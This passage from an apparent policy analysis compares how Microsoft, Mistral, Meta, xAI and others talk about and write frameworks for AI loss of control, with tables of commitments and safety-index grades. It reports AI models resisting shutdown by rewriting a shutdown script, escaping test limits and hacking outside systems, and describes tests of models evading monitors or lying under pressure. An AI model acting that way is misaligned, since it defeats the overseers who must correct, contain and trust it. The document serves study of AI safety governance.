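Regulation gave Mensch another reason to play down extreme risks. In 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, he argued that lawmakers should regulate the uses of AI and not the models. That position is easier to defend if the models aren't dangerous. Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, describes loss of control as science fiction, but in July 2025 the company agreed to sign the EU's code of practice, and so promised to assess that risk.

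### What Suleyman says nobody has solved

Suleyman announced Microsoft's superintelligence team on November 6, 2025. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he distinguishes containment (securing and controlling a system) from alignment (making it "care" enough about people not to harm them). He writes that every lab, startup and government would have to keep doing both forever, because the systems would keep getting smarter. He says no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met "has a reassuring answer" to how anyone could guarantee safety.

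To see how demanding this is, suppose that 20 developers build such systems and that each has a 1% chance per year, an invented figure, of losing control of one. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If one careful developer refuses to build, the chance falls only to about 85%. Suleyman recognizes this problem. He writes that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster, and that preventing this will take coordination among companies and governments.

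He proposes instead to build "humanist superintelligence," which would consist mostly of systems for particular fields, such as medicine or energy, with limits on how much they can do on their own. He thinks these systems would pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges." In an interview for *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025), he said that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission."

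This is a sensible response to an unsolved problem, since a system that only diagnoses diseases has fewer ways to cause a catastrophe than one that can do anything. But keeping a system narrow is difficult. Suleyman's main example is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that solved 85% of a set of very hard diagnostic cases, while doctors solved about 20%. MAI-DxO coordinates general-purpose language models and got its best results with one from OpenAI, so a narrow product can depend on a broad model that somebody still has to align. Another of his examples, an AI companion that helps everyone learn, act and be productive, is hardly narrow.

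He has also said that Microsoft has to "train frontier models of all scales" to be self-sufficient, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*. If it trains such models, it will face the same alignment problem as other frontier developers.

### What Microsoft would refuse to build

Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Suleyman promised Microsoft would not continue to develop a system with "the potential to run away from us." He thought this should be obvious but was a "novel position in the industry." The position wasn't entirely new, since Anthropic had said in 2023 that nobody should build such systems if alignment turned out to be impossible. But Suleyman's promise is less conditional than most, because it doesn't depend on whether rivals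 stop too.

Suleyman became more alarmed in 2026. In September he described advanced AI as a potential "new silicon species" (*AI Could Become a 'New Silicon Species', Says Mustafa Suleyman*, Eastern Eye, 2026). He still wouldn't put a number on the danger, and in *'Now's the time' for top labs to coordinate on safety* (Herrera, 2026) he called an Anthropic researcher's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction "not really a helpful frame." He wanted labs to tell responsible third parties how capable their models were, but wouldn't say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact.

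The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) reports that Suleyman told Axios "if we can't align it we should not build it" on November 30, the day Amodei and OpenAI's leaders published their proposals. International Business Times' *If AI cannot be aligned with humans, companies should stop building it* (2026) presents his statement as advice to the whole industry.

The rule is clearly stated but hard to apply. Developers mostly find out whether a model is aligned by testing it after training, and their tests can miss misalignment. So the rule has to mean something like stopping whenever the evidence that the next, stronger model is aligned isn't good enough. Suleyman hasn't said how good that evidence must be. In his 2025 essay he asked how certain anyone could be of not losing control, and "who makes that assessment?" A year later, Microsoft still hadn't given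 a public answer that would let outsiders tell when it should stop.

The promise also seems to cover only what Microsoft builds. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. If Suleyman's team stopped work on a dangerous system, Microsoft could keep selling a rival's system.

### The code of conduct and the dispute with Anthropic

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models on September 14, 2026. Under the draft, the models must never resist correction or shutdown, and must communicate in ways people can understand. The 37-page code will guide model development from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Microsoft had been working on it for five or six months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*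 (2026), so the work began before Amodei called for a slowdown.

These rules describe how an aligned model should behave, but Microsoft still has to train a model that follows them, including in situations its trainers didn't foresee. DeepSeek's V4 Pro tried to rewrite its shutdown script in some tests, and a rule against doing so would not by itself have stopped it.

Two days later Suleyman said that AI systems are not conscious and that the way Anthropic trains Claude could make AI impossible to control (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*). EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* reports that he objects to giving Claude's own welfare a place in its training. TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic* quotes his warning that, without an urgent public debate, AI could become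 a "catastrophic threat to human civilization."

The worry is reasonable, because a model that has learned to value its own welfare may have one more reason to resist being switched off. But Stuart Russell's coffee robot has no concern for its own welfare and resists anyway, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. Microsoft could therefore leave welfare out of training entirely and still face most of the risk that its models will resist shutdown.

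### One executive's view or the company's

Microsoft talked about controlling AI before it hired Suleyman in March 2024. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In commitments published that July, Microsoft (2023) promised practices that would keep high-risk models "safe, secure, and within human control." In October it supported a global licensing system for frontier models, according to a summary of its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response*. But it didn't yet present controlling superintelligence as a purpose of its AI work.

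The humanist language now appears outside Suleyman's essays too. Microsoft AI, the division he runs, put "Humanist Superintelligence" at the top of its home page. In November 2026, The Humanist Review, a website with Microsoft's header, published a conversation between Suleyman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

Microsoft's company-wide documents emphasize other subjects. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) focuses on capabilities that threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. In the foreword to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, writes about the need for agility as AI improves and spreads. Discussing these subjects is consistent with Suleyman's position, but it is not the same as saying that nobody knows how to align superintelligence.

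So the position belongs to a division of Microsoft and not only to Suleyman, but it may still depend on him. He seems to allow for this himself, since EconoTimes reports that he would oppose welfare protections for AI models as long as he remained in his job.

### The two companies' answers

| Question | Mistral | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Is loss of control a real risk? | Mensch calls extreme risks "still science fiction" | Yes |
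| How hard is alignment? | No clear answer | Unsolved for superintelligence; easier for narrow systems |
| Will a solution arrive in time? | No clear answer | No forecast; build limited systems in the meantime |
| What would make the company stop? | No clear answer | A system it can't align or control, with no published test for this |

Mistral's blanks follow from its first answer, since a company that thinks a danger is fictional has little reason to say when that danger would make it stop.

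Neither company has a single controlling owner, so that kind of ownership can't fully explain why developers without a safety mission say such different things. Rank doesn't explain the contrast well either, because both companies were trying to catch up with the leading labs. Marketing is also a weak explanation, because if fear sold AI, Mensch would have had a reason to spread it too.

The leaders' careers explain more, but both worked at DeepMind, a company that takes extinction seriously, and they still have different views. Suleyman co-founded it in 2010, and Mensch was a researcher there before starting Mistral. Before joining Microsoft, Suleyman wrote *The Coming Wave*, a book about containing powerful technologies, and signed the 2023 statement on extinction. But in September 2023, when he ran the startup Inflection AI, he told MIT Technology Review that the discussion of existential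 risk had been a "completely bonkers distraction" from more practical problems. Mensch said nearly the same thing in 2026. Suleyman's concern about containment therefore predates his job at Microsoft, but his emphasis on superintelligence seems to be newer. AI improved enormously in between, which may be enough to explain the change.

His emphasis also grew just as Microsoft needed a way to describe its own frontier models. Goldman and Kahn (2025) explain in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* that Microsoft's deal with OpenAI had limited what it could build. After renegotiating the deal, Microsoft entered an expensive race late. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) describes the new team as a sign that the company meant to catch up. Promising safer AI gave the company a way to stand out without having the best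 model.

Microsoft's customers make this promise more valuable. Suleyman told Bloomberg (2025) that 90% of the companies in the S&P 500 used Microsoft's products, that the company had earned their trust by being careful, and that humanist superintelligence was part of staying careful. Mistral's customers worry instead about depending on American suppliers. Each leader emphasizes a danger that his company can offer to protect its customers from.

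Regulation explains less, since Mensch dismisses extreme risks even though his company, Mistral, is based in the EU. The code may affect what Mistral writes in its compliance documents without changing what he says in interviews.

The coupling hypothesis would predict this contrast, since neither company's business depends on alignment being hard but solvable. But the prediction is loose, as it was for DeepSeek, because almost any pair of answers would have satisfied it.

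### Whether Microsoft now has a safety rationale

In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, an essay for Project Syndicate, Suleyman (2025) writes that his team's "core mission is to keep humanity secure and firmly in control." If the team were a new company, that sentence alone would be a good reason to group it with Anthropic.

But a safety rationale also requires the claim that the world is safer with Microsoft at the frontier. Suleyman comes close to claiming this when he offers humanist superintelligence as an alternative to more dangerous kinds, but he doesn't explain how building it would stop anyone else from building the dangerous ones. Amodei tries to explain this with his "Race to the Top." Suleyman relies on coordination instead, which Microsoft could call for without training a frontier model. When he explains why Microsoft should train its own models, he talks about self-sufficiency.

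Microsoft therefore still belongs among the companies without a safety mission, though less clearly than it did in 2024. Moving it would make the coupling hypothesis look stronger than it is. That would leave Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek in the group, and Alexandr Wang's warning at Meta would be the only prominent case of a leader there doubting that anyone could control superintelligence. A reader might then conclude that companies without a safety mission rarely admit the problem, when one of the plainest admissions had been counted in the other group.

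## How written frameworks and outside safety grades compare

In a safety framework dated June 30, 2026, xAI (2026) called the exact scenarios for loss of control "speculative." That August, Elon Musk reportedly told staff that AI would inevitably become too advanced for people to control. Mistral, by contrast, has promised European regulators that it will assess a risk its chief executive calls science fiction.

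Comparing only what leaders say would miss both cases. A safety framework usually has more authors than a speech, including lawyers, and some of its readers are regulators who can fine the company.

### Meta's second framework

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, didn't cover loss of control. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version, added it on April 7, 2026. Meta defines it as a situation in which people lose, and can't feasibly regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems that could have significant effects in the real world. It doesn't try to list the disasters that might follow. It tracks the failure of two controls that it has today:

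- **Testing before release** fails if AI development speeds up until new behaviors appear faster than Meta can test for them, or if models behave differently in tests from how they behave in use.
- **Monitoring during use** fails if a model disables its monitors, or learns to hide its bad behavior from them.

In a footnote, Meta says it assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow if people lost control of a system and it stopped performing as intended. This is a sensible starting point because nobody has to guess how the system would cause the harm. Four months earlier, Meta still employed Yann LeCun, who expected engineers to make AI safe much as they had made jets safe.

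Meta tests for these failures in two stages. The first covers fairly simple skills, such as consistently doing programming work that would take a professional two hours or more, or carrying out a hidden side task while doing the assigned task almost as well as usual. A model with any of these skills goes on to harder tests of whether it can do the work of a senior research engineer at Meta and whether it can recognize a monitor and get around it unnoticed.

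Meta also measures whether a model tends to misbehave, and gives two example thresholds. The model should score at least 40% on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. It should score at most 50% on a test of misalignment in agents. If the MASK score is the share of answers without a lie, a model could lie in 60% of its answers and still pass. Meta says it may revise these numbers and will weigh them alongside other evidence.

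The framework has a gap in its coverage of containment failures, such as a model copying itself out of the company or acquiring computing power on its own. Meta lists these failures as a subject that needs more research before anyone can test for them rigorously. By early August, one of Meta's own models had escaped the limits of a test and hacked another company.

The new framework also changed Meta's measure for a model at the "critical" level from "Stop" in 2025 to "Develop with Mitigations." This is partly a change of wording, because the two rules are nearly the same. Under the old rule Meta would stop if it couldn't reduce the risk, and under the new one it will continue only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower. Meta also made the higher risk levels easier to reach, since a model now has to "substantially contribute" to a dangerous scenario rather than "uniquely enable"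 one.

More models should therefore reach the critical level, but reaching it now leads to a search for safeguards, so it matters a lot who decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Meta assigns that decision to its director of alignment and risk and its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who also runs the division that builds the models. Wang's writing in November suggests he is as worried about superintelligence as almost anyone in his position, but he would still be ruling on his own team's work.

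### Four versions from xAI

xAI (2025) published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised an update within three months. The update took six. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated August 20, the company already called loss-of-control scenarios speculative. But it also wrote that AI systems might develop values misaligned with humanity's interests and "inflict widespread harms upon the public," which is much closer to how Musk talks.

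xAI set a weak threshold for this worry. It would release a model if its dishonesty rate on MASK was below 50%. A model that lies on 49% of such questions, independently each time, would meet that standard, but its chance of answering ten of them without lying would be 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks developers' safety practices, reviewed the framework in a post titled *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. Its main objection to the threshold is that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. That may be slightly too strong, since a system would probably have to deceive someone to escape control. But a model can answer questions truthfully and still do something harmful that nobody thought to ask about.

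xAI also didn't apply its own rule consistently. As the AI Lab Watch post points out, xAI said that the MASK results for one model, Grok Code Fast 1, raised no serious concerns because the model was meant for programming agents and not for general use. The framework contained no such exception. It is an odd exception to make, too, because an agent that writes and runs code has more ways to escape control than a chatbot does.

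By June 2026 xAI had removed the MASK threshold and every other numerical threshold. It still described loss-of-control scenarios as speculative, but it had cut the sentence about misaligned values, an admission that had balanced that description.

xAI's June 2026 framework includes a new commitment to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if the company judges the risks acceptable. As written, this covers training, so it goes further than anything Musk has promised in public. But xAI doesn't say what level of risk is acceptable, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it had broken the promise.

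One explanation for the gap between Musk and his company is that a business plays down loss of control in documents that regulators and investors read. SpaceX's share filing fits this, since its warnings about Grok left out loss of control. Anthropic's doesn't. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Both companies were writing for American investors under the same securities law, so the difference is some evidence that a safety mission affects even the documents lawyers write. (Anthropic also had less choice. After so many public warnings from its chief executive, leaving them out of the prospectus would have looked like concealment, and SpaceX has rockets and satellites to discuss as well.)

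### Laws and promises that ask for the same words

Governments had been asking developers for frameworks since the Seoul commitments of May 2024, which set a deadline of February 2025. In an earlier version of its framework, Meta said it was acting in line with these commitments. Meta published its first framework and xAI published its draft in the month of the deadline.

California then made the request compulsory for large developers. Its law SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and requires them to publish a framework and follow it. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated two days before, quotes the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, in which a model does one of three things:

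- gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

California's law influenced xAI's framework. In August 2025, xAI set its threshold for harm at 100 deaths. In December, it adopted the law's figure of 50 people and added that it would check models for risks such as evading oversight before using them widely inside the company.

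Meta's second framework has traces of the same law. It defines a frontier model partly by a training run of at least 10²⁶ operations, the same figure California uses. A passage about AI controlling drones has the same wording as the statute, "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision."

The European Union's code of practice had a similar effect. In June 2026, xAI reorganized its framework around the code's four risks and credited the code for the terms. Its new condition for going ahead with a model also closely follows the code's wording. Although xAI's founder has warned about losing control of AI for over a decade, the company defines loss of control almost exactly as DeepSeek does, as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

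On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that developers of frontier models should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking systems in unintended ways.
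2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone else and oversees the repairs.

The accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it "morally binding," and Basu describes it as Washington's decision to let the industry regulate itself after a run of safety failures. Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* also quotes him saying that with the president and the other companies, "we can win safely."

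Amodei, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg all signed this promise to monitor alignment, although they disagree about what alignment is for. Zuckerberg wants each agent to serve its own user, and Musk doesn't expect people to stay in control of superintelligence. Because all three could accept the text, it is probably weak evidence of what any of them believes.

| Developer | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | White House accord, 2026 | Published framework |
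|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed | Yes |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Signed (as Google) | Signed (as Google) | Signed (as Google) | Yes |
| xAI | Signed | Safety chapter only | Signed | Yes |
| Meta | Signed | Refused | Signed | Yes |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | No | Yes |
| Mistral | Signed | Signed | No | None by June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | Summary, December 2026 |

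The chipmaker Nvidia was the sixth signatory of the accord. Microsoft's absence is surprising given how Mustafa Suleyman talks, though the company's own framework lists loss of control among the capability thresholds.

The companies' missions don't predict which commitments they signed. Mistral signed the European code, while Meta refused but later wrote several pages on loss of control. Mistral's lack of a public framework is harder to excuse because it had promised one at Seoul. It may have written one without publishing it, since the European code requires companies to show their frameworks to regulators but often lets them publish only a summary, or nothing.

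Regulation also seems to affect which questions companies answer in their frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds that companies' policies tend to cover topics such as when to run tests, who is accountable and how to update the policy. Meta and xAI both write about whether loss of control is a risk and about the conditions for going ahead. They admit that it is hard to test for misalignment, but neither estimates how hard alignment itself is or whether a solution will arrive in time, and no regulator asks them to. Speeches and essays are still the better evidence on those two questions, which are the main test of the coupling hypothesis.

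### The 2026 safety index

Outside reviewers have tried to judge what companies do as well as what they write. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers nine developers, but not Microsoft. The institute collected evidence up to June 3, sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas, and gave it to seven experts. Each expert graded the companies in each area, weighing the indicators as they thought best, and the institute averaged their grades.

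| Developer | Overall score (A+ is 4.3) | Existential safety | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

The three companies with a safety mission average about 2.32, and the other six about 0.75. If mission had nothing to do with the grades and every ranking were equally likely, three companies named in advance would take the top three places with probability

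3! × 6! / 9! = 1/84.

This is weak evidence that a safety mission explains how companies differ, partly because nobody really named the three companies in advance. They had led the previous edition too, and anyone who sorts the companies today knows that.

The figure also depends on leaving xAI out of the safety-mission group. If xAI is counted in that group because of Musk's warnings, the group's four members rank first, second, third and seventh. Seven of the 126 possible sets of four places have a rank sum at least as low, so the probability of doing this well by chance is 1 in 18. If the comparison covers only the five American companies, to allow for differences between countries, a given three companies would take the top three places by chance one time in ten.

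Answering the institute's survey is a still better predictor, and it has little to do with mission. The five companies that answered took the top five places, which would happen by chance once in 126 cases. The exact odds deserve little weight, because Z.ai beat Alibaba by only a hundredth of a point. The index partly measures willingness to talk to the institute, since answering is one of its 37 indicators and lets a company tell reviewers about good practices they would otherwise have missed.

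More fundamentally, the index grades companies on practice and disclosure, whereas the coupling hypothesis is about their claims. A company whose statements about alignment exactly suited its business could get any grade. A safety mission may well also improve a company's conduct, for instance by attracting safety researchers, without making its statements more or less convenient for the business.

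The grades by area are more informative than the totals. When the grades are converted into points, the three safety-mission companies lead by an average of about 2.0 in both risk assessment and information sharing, but only about 1.2 in existential safety, the area closest to their stated mission. The lead is smaller there partly because the other six companies all got an F and couldn't score any lower. But each of the three also got its own worst grade in that area. The index's reviewers called even the constructive efforts "entirely inadequate" and questioned whether methods such as reading a model's chain of thought were enough, because "detection is not prevention."

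The institute also campaigns on AI, so it isn't a neutral judge. It organized the March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause and the October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, and one of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed the 2025 statement. Several reviewers are campaigners as well as experts. David Krueger initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, which the heads of all three top companies signed, and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, the group that publicized former OpenAI employees' criticism of xAI. The reviewers knew which company's evidence they were reading, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much they disagreed.

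Simple favoritism doesn't explain the results very well, though. Musk signed the 2023 letter, yet his company, xAI, got a failing grade. The leading companies also got poor grades on existential safety, and in the Future of Life Institute's summary Krueger calls the industry's lack of progress toward credible safety plans "scandalous." AI Lab Watch offers some independent support for the low opinion of xAI's framework, but its reviewer also worries about catastrophic misalignment. Someone who thought such worries were overblown might have graded all these documents quite differently.

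### Meta rises and xAI falls

Changes over time are a better test than a single ranking, because a company's country and general reputation mostly stay the same. Meta's score rose from 1.06 in July 2025 to 1.10 that December and 1.32 in July 2026. Over the same three editions, xAI's score fell from 1.23 to 1.17 to 0.65, although its founder warns more about AI than Meta's founder does.

The editions aren't perfectly comparable because the institute added two indicators in 2026, on how companies respond to serious incidents and on military use. The reviewers may also have become stricter, since four companies' letter grades fell and only Meta's rose. But stricter grading would make Meta's rise more impressive, and it can't easily explain why xAI lost so much more than most companies.

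The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with describing in more detail how it identifies risks, and with paying outsiders to find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. It says it found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and that xAI had no data on whether its models could do AI research and no procedure linking breached thresholds to release decisions. Musk would probably reject the complaint about the safety team, because he thinks separate safety departments are fake. The other two are harder to dismiss, and xAI's June framework, published after the institute stopped collecting evidence, doesn't clearly resolve them.

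Meta improved before Zuckerberg argued that wide distribution would keep people safe and before Wang's warning, so a new public message about the danger didn't cause the improvement. The laws that took effect around the same time are a likelier cause, though they also applied to xAI.

### Weaker pledges to pause

In the index, the Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, whatever their mission, have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approaches a red line. Some have made the pause depend on what competitors do. The reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost." The institute's first recommendation to Anthropic is to reverse the retreat in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

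Competition explains more simply than the safety rationale why all four companies softened their language, because any company falls behind if it stops while its rivals continue. The safety rationale predicts the change at the three companies with a safety mission, but Meta made it too, months before Zuckerberg offered anything like that rationale. At most, the mission gave the other three a better argument for the same change.

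By June, leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also said they would support a slowdown or pause. The institute notes that every such offer depended on rivals in several countries stopping at the same time, on terms everyone could verify, and that nobody had defined what would start or end a pause. This criticism is now partly out of date because in November, without waiting for others, Anthropic delayed a training run and OpenAI said it had paused work on its most capable models. Both steps were temporary, however, and neither company has restored a general pledge to stop alone at a red line.

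The institute's reviewers also concluded that companies' actions on safety fall short of their rhetoric. They name Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, saying that their leaders' reassuring messages don't match the companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. According to Basu, the New York Times later reported, on the day of the White House accord, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Anthropic, which has the best-graded framework and isn't on the reviewers' list, has reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino.

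Two of the three companies on the list have a safety mission, and the third is Musk's company. This is less damning than it sounds, because a company's conduct can only fall short of safety claims it has made. Mistral came last in the index but isn't on the list, and its leader has claimed very little about safety.

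## Whether having a safety mission explains what a developer says

The table below gives each developer's answers to the four questions, with dates because several developers have changed their minds. Meta has three rows because Yann LeCun, Mark Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang disagree. Z.ai, a Beijing company without a safety mission, is included as a ninth developer. "No clear answer" means the developer had not given a clear answer by early December 2026.

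| Developer | Is loss of control a real risk? | How hard is alignment? | Will a solution arrive in time? | What would make it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes (May 2023) | Hard, but careful builders can make the risk very small (Nov. 2026) | More likely with an extra year or two (Sept. 2026) | Coming to believe that safe AI is impossible (Nov. 2026) |
| OpenAI | Yes (May 2023) | Unsolved at every lab (Sept. 2026) | Perhaps not at the present pace (Sept. 2026) | Limits that all developers share (Nov. 2026) |
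| Google DeepMind | Yes (May 2023) | Many open problems (Apr. 2025), but tractable (Jan. 2026) | Yes, given time and cooperation (Jan. 2026) | A pause that everyone joined (Jan. 2026) |
| xAI | Musk: yes (2014). Company: "speculative" (June 2026) | Safe if AI seeks the truth (July 2023); inevitably beyond human control (Aug. 2026) | No clear answer | Risks it judges unacceptable, with no level given (June 2026) |
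| Meta: LeCun, who left at the end of 2025 | No (2019 onward) | Ordinary engineering (2024) | Yes, by trial and error (2024) | No clear answer |
| Meta: Zuckerberg | Yes, but concentrated power worries him more (Aug. 2026) | Competition will push labs to get it right (Sept. 2026) | Wide use would show that labs had solved it (Aug. 2026) | Signs of harmful behavior, undefined (Aug. 2026) |
| Meta: Wang | Yes (Nov. 2026) | Control of a vastly smarter AI is "hard to imagine" (Nov. 2026) | No clear answer | No clear answer |
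| Microsoft | Yes (May 2023) | Unsolved for superintelligence, easier for narrow systems (Nov. 2025) | No clear answer | A system it can't align (Nov. 2026) |
| Mistral | "Still science fiction" (Feb. 2026) | No clear answer | No clear answer | No clear answer |
| DeepSeek | Yes, after years of silence (Dec. 2026) | No clear answer | No clear answer | It would withhold a model that crossed its red lines (Dec. 2026) |
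| Z.ai | Its chief executive signed a statement against building superintelligence (Oct. 2025) | No clear answer | No clear answer | Risks above limits it promised to set (May 2024) |

The three companies with a safety mission all say in some form that alignment is hard but solvable, given enough time and cooperation. The other six vary much more. Mistral's Arthur Mensch denies the danger, as LeCun did at Meta. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral say nothing about the two middle questions. Wang, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman are as alarmed as almost anyone at Anthropic, but none of them has predicted a solution.

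Zuckerberg redefines alignment by saying that agents should "share a person's goals and values, not our company's." Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* quotes this statement and raises the case of a person who values bullying or misinformation. Zuckerberg would answer that Meta also sets legal and safety limits. But his definition makes what he says about alignment hard to compare with what anyone else says, because he can report good progress without claiming that people could control a superintelligence.

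### A similar table with fourteen voices

Michael Parekh, who writes a newsletter about the AI industry, made a table in September of the main risk that each of fourteen voices named, along with the remedy, the timeline and who would decide (*The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, 2026). He found that every voice from a US lab named loss of control except Zuckerberg, who named concentration of power, and LeCun, who thought talk of doom was itself the harm.

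The primary texts only partly support this. In his essay for Meta, Zuckerberg calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety," but he also warns that a self-improving AI could overturn that balance. He therefore mentions loss of control, as something a bad balance would cause. LeCun is a real exception, but he had left Meta by then.

Parekh also omits Sam Altman from his list of people who name loss of control, although Altman is in the table. Altman's record is mixed. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a review of what technology executives had said up to late 2024, reports that in February 2015 he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. In November 2023 he expected "the best world ever," and the only drawback he specified in a September 2024 essay was job disruption. By November 2025 his company was again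 calling the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic," according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025).

A bigger problem is choosing whose statements to include. Parekh uses Demis Hassabis and Google DeepMind's safety paper to represent Google. He could have chosen Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who said in February 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out," according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025). The table above has the same weakness. It relies mostly on Suleyman to represent Microsoft, but Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up," according to Obsolete. People who worry about losing control of AI talk about it more than people who don't, so any table of well-known statements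 will exaggerate how alarmed the companies are.

The fourteen voices also come from fewer than fourteen companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have two rows each, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton don't run frontier developers, and Microsoft and Mistral are missing. Parekh's finding therefore shows only that, among the people leading AI work at the six big American developers in September 2026, Zuckerberg was the only one who put a danger other than loss of control first. Two months later Wang, who runs Zuckerberg's AI division, put loss of control first.

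### Which predictions held

The coupling hypothesis predicted that leaders of companies with a safety mission would not call alignment trivial or hopeless, and none of the three companies' leaders has called it either since 2023. The nearest thing to an exception came in June 2015, when Altman was helping to found OpenAI. According to Obsolete, he said that AI would "probably, most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He was presumably half joking, but he could hardly repeat the joke now that he heads an established company.

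The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) found that six employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind had signed the statement against building superintelligence, but none of the three companies' leaders had. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, did sign. We would expect this pattern if leaders couldn't oppose building superintelligence when their companies exist to build it safely. But nobody from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba had signed either, and ordinary commercial interest explains the missing signatures just as well.

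The hypothesis also predicted that companies with a safety mission would make stopping depend on what their rivals do. This mostly held, but Meta, which has no safety mission, also weakened its pledge to pause, so the prediction doesn't distinguish the two groups very well.

A third prediction was that the companies without a safety mission would differ more from one another. They do, but there are twice as many of them, and a larger group usually covers a wider range. If every company picked its position at random on a line from 0 (no danger) to 1 (certain disaster), *n* companies would on average cover (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) of the line, which is 50% for three companies and about 71% for six. So some of the difference in spread would appear even if mission had no effect.

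The hypothesis was least accurate about changes of mind, which it implied would be easier for companies without a safety mission. OpenAI went from promising to solve alignment in four years to saying that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control. Dario Amodei went from seeing little point in a pause to asking for a slowdown. By contrast, Mensch said much the same thing in 2026 as in 2024, and LeCun has hardly changed his position since 2019. OpenAI and Anthropic did keep to positions that still justified building AI, but if that is all the hypothesis explains, it only limits which positions a company can take and doesn't predict how readily the company changes them.

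### Cases that separate the explanations

Meta's message changed even though it still had no safety mission. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute still described Zuckerberg and LeCun as the strongest voices against existential concerns at any major company. By November the institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) found no strategy for existential safety at Meta, but it did find signs that the company had begun to engage with the subject. In 2026 Meta added loss of control to its safety framework, and Wang wrote his warning.

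LeCun's departure can't explain all of this, because Zuckerberg ran the company throughout and his own message changed too. Obsolete reports that when an interviewer asked him in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical." In April 2024 he said only that nothing anyone built in the next year would come close to that kind of risk. By August 2026 he was explaining how to prevent a takeover.

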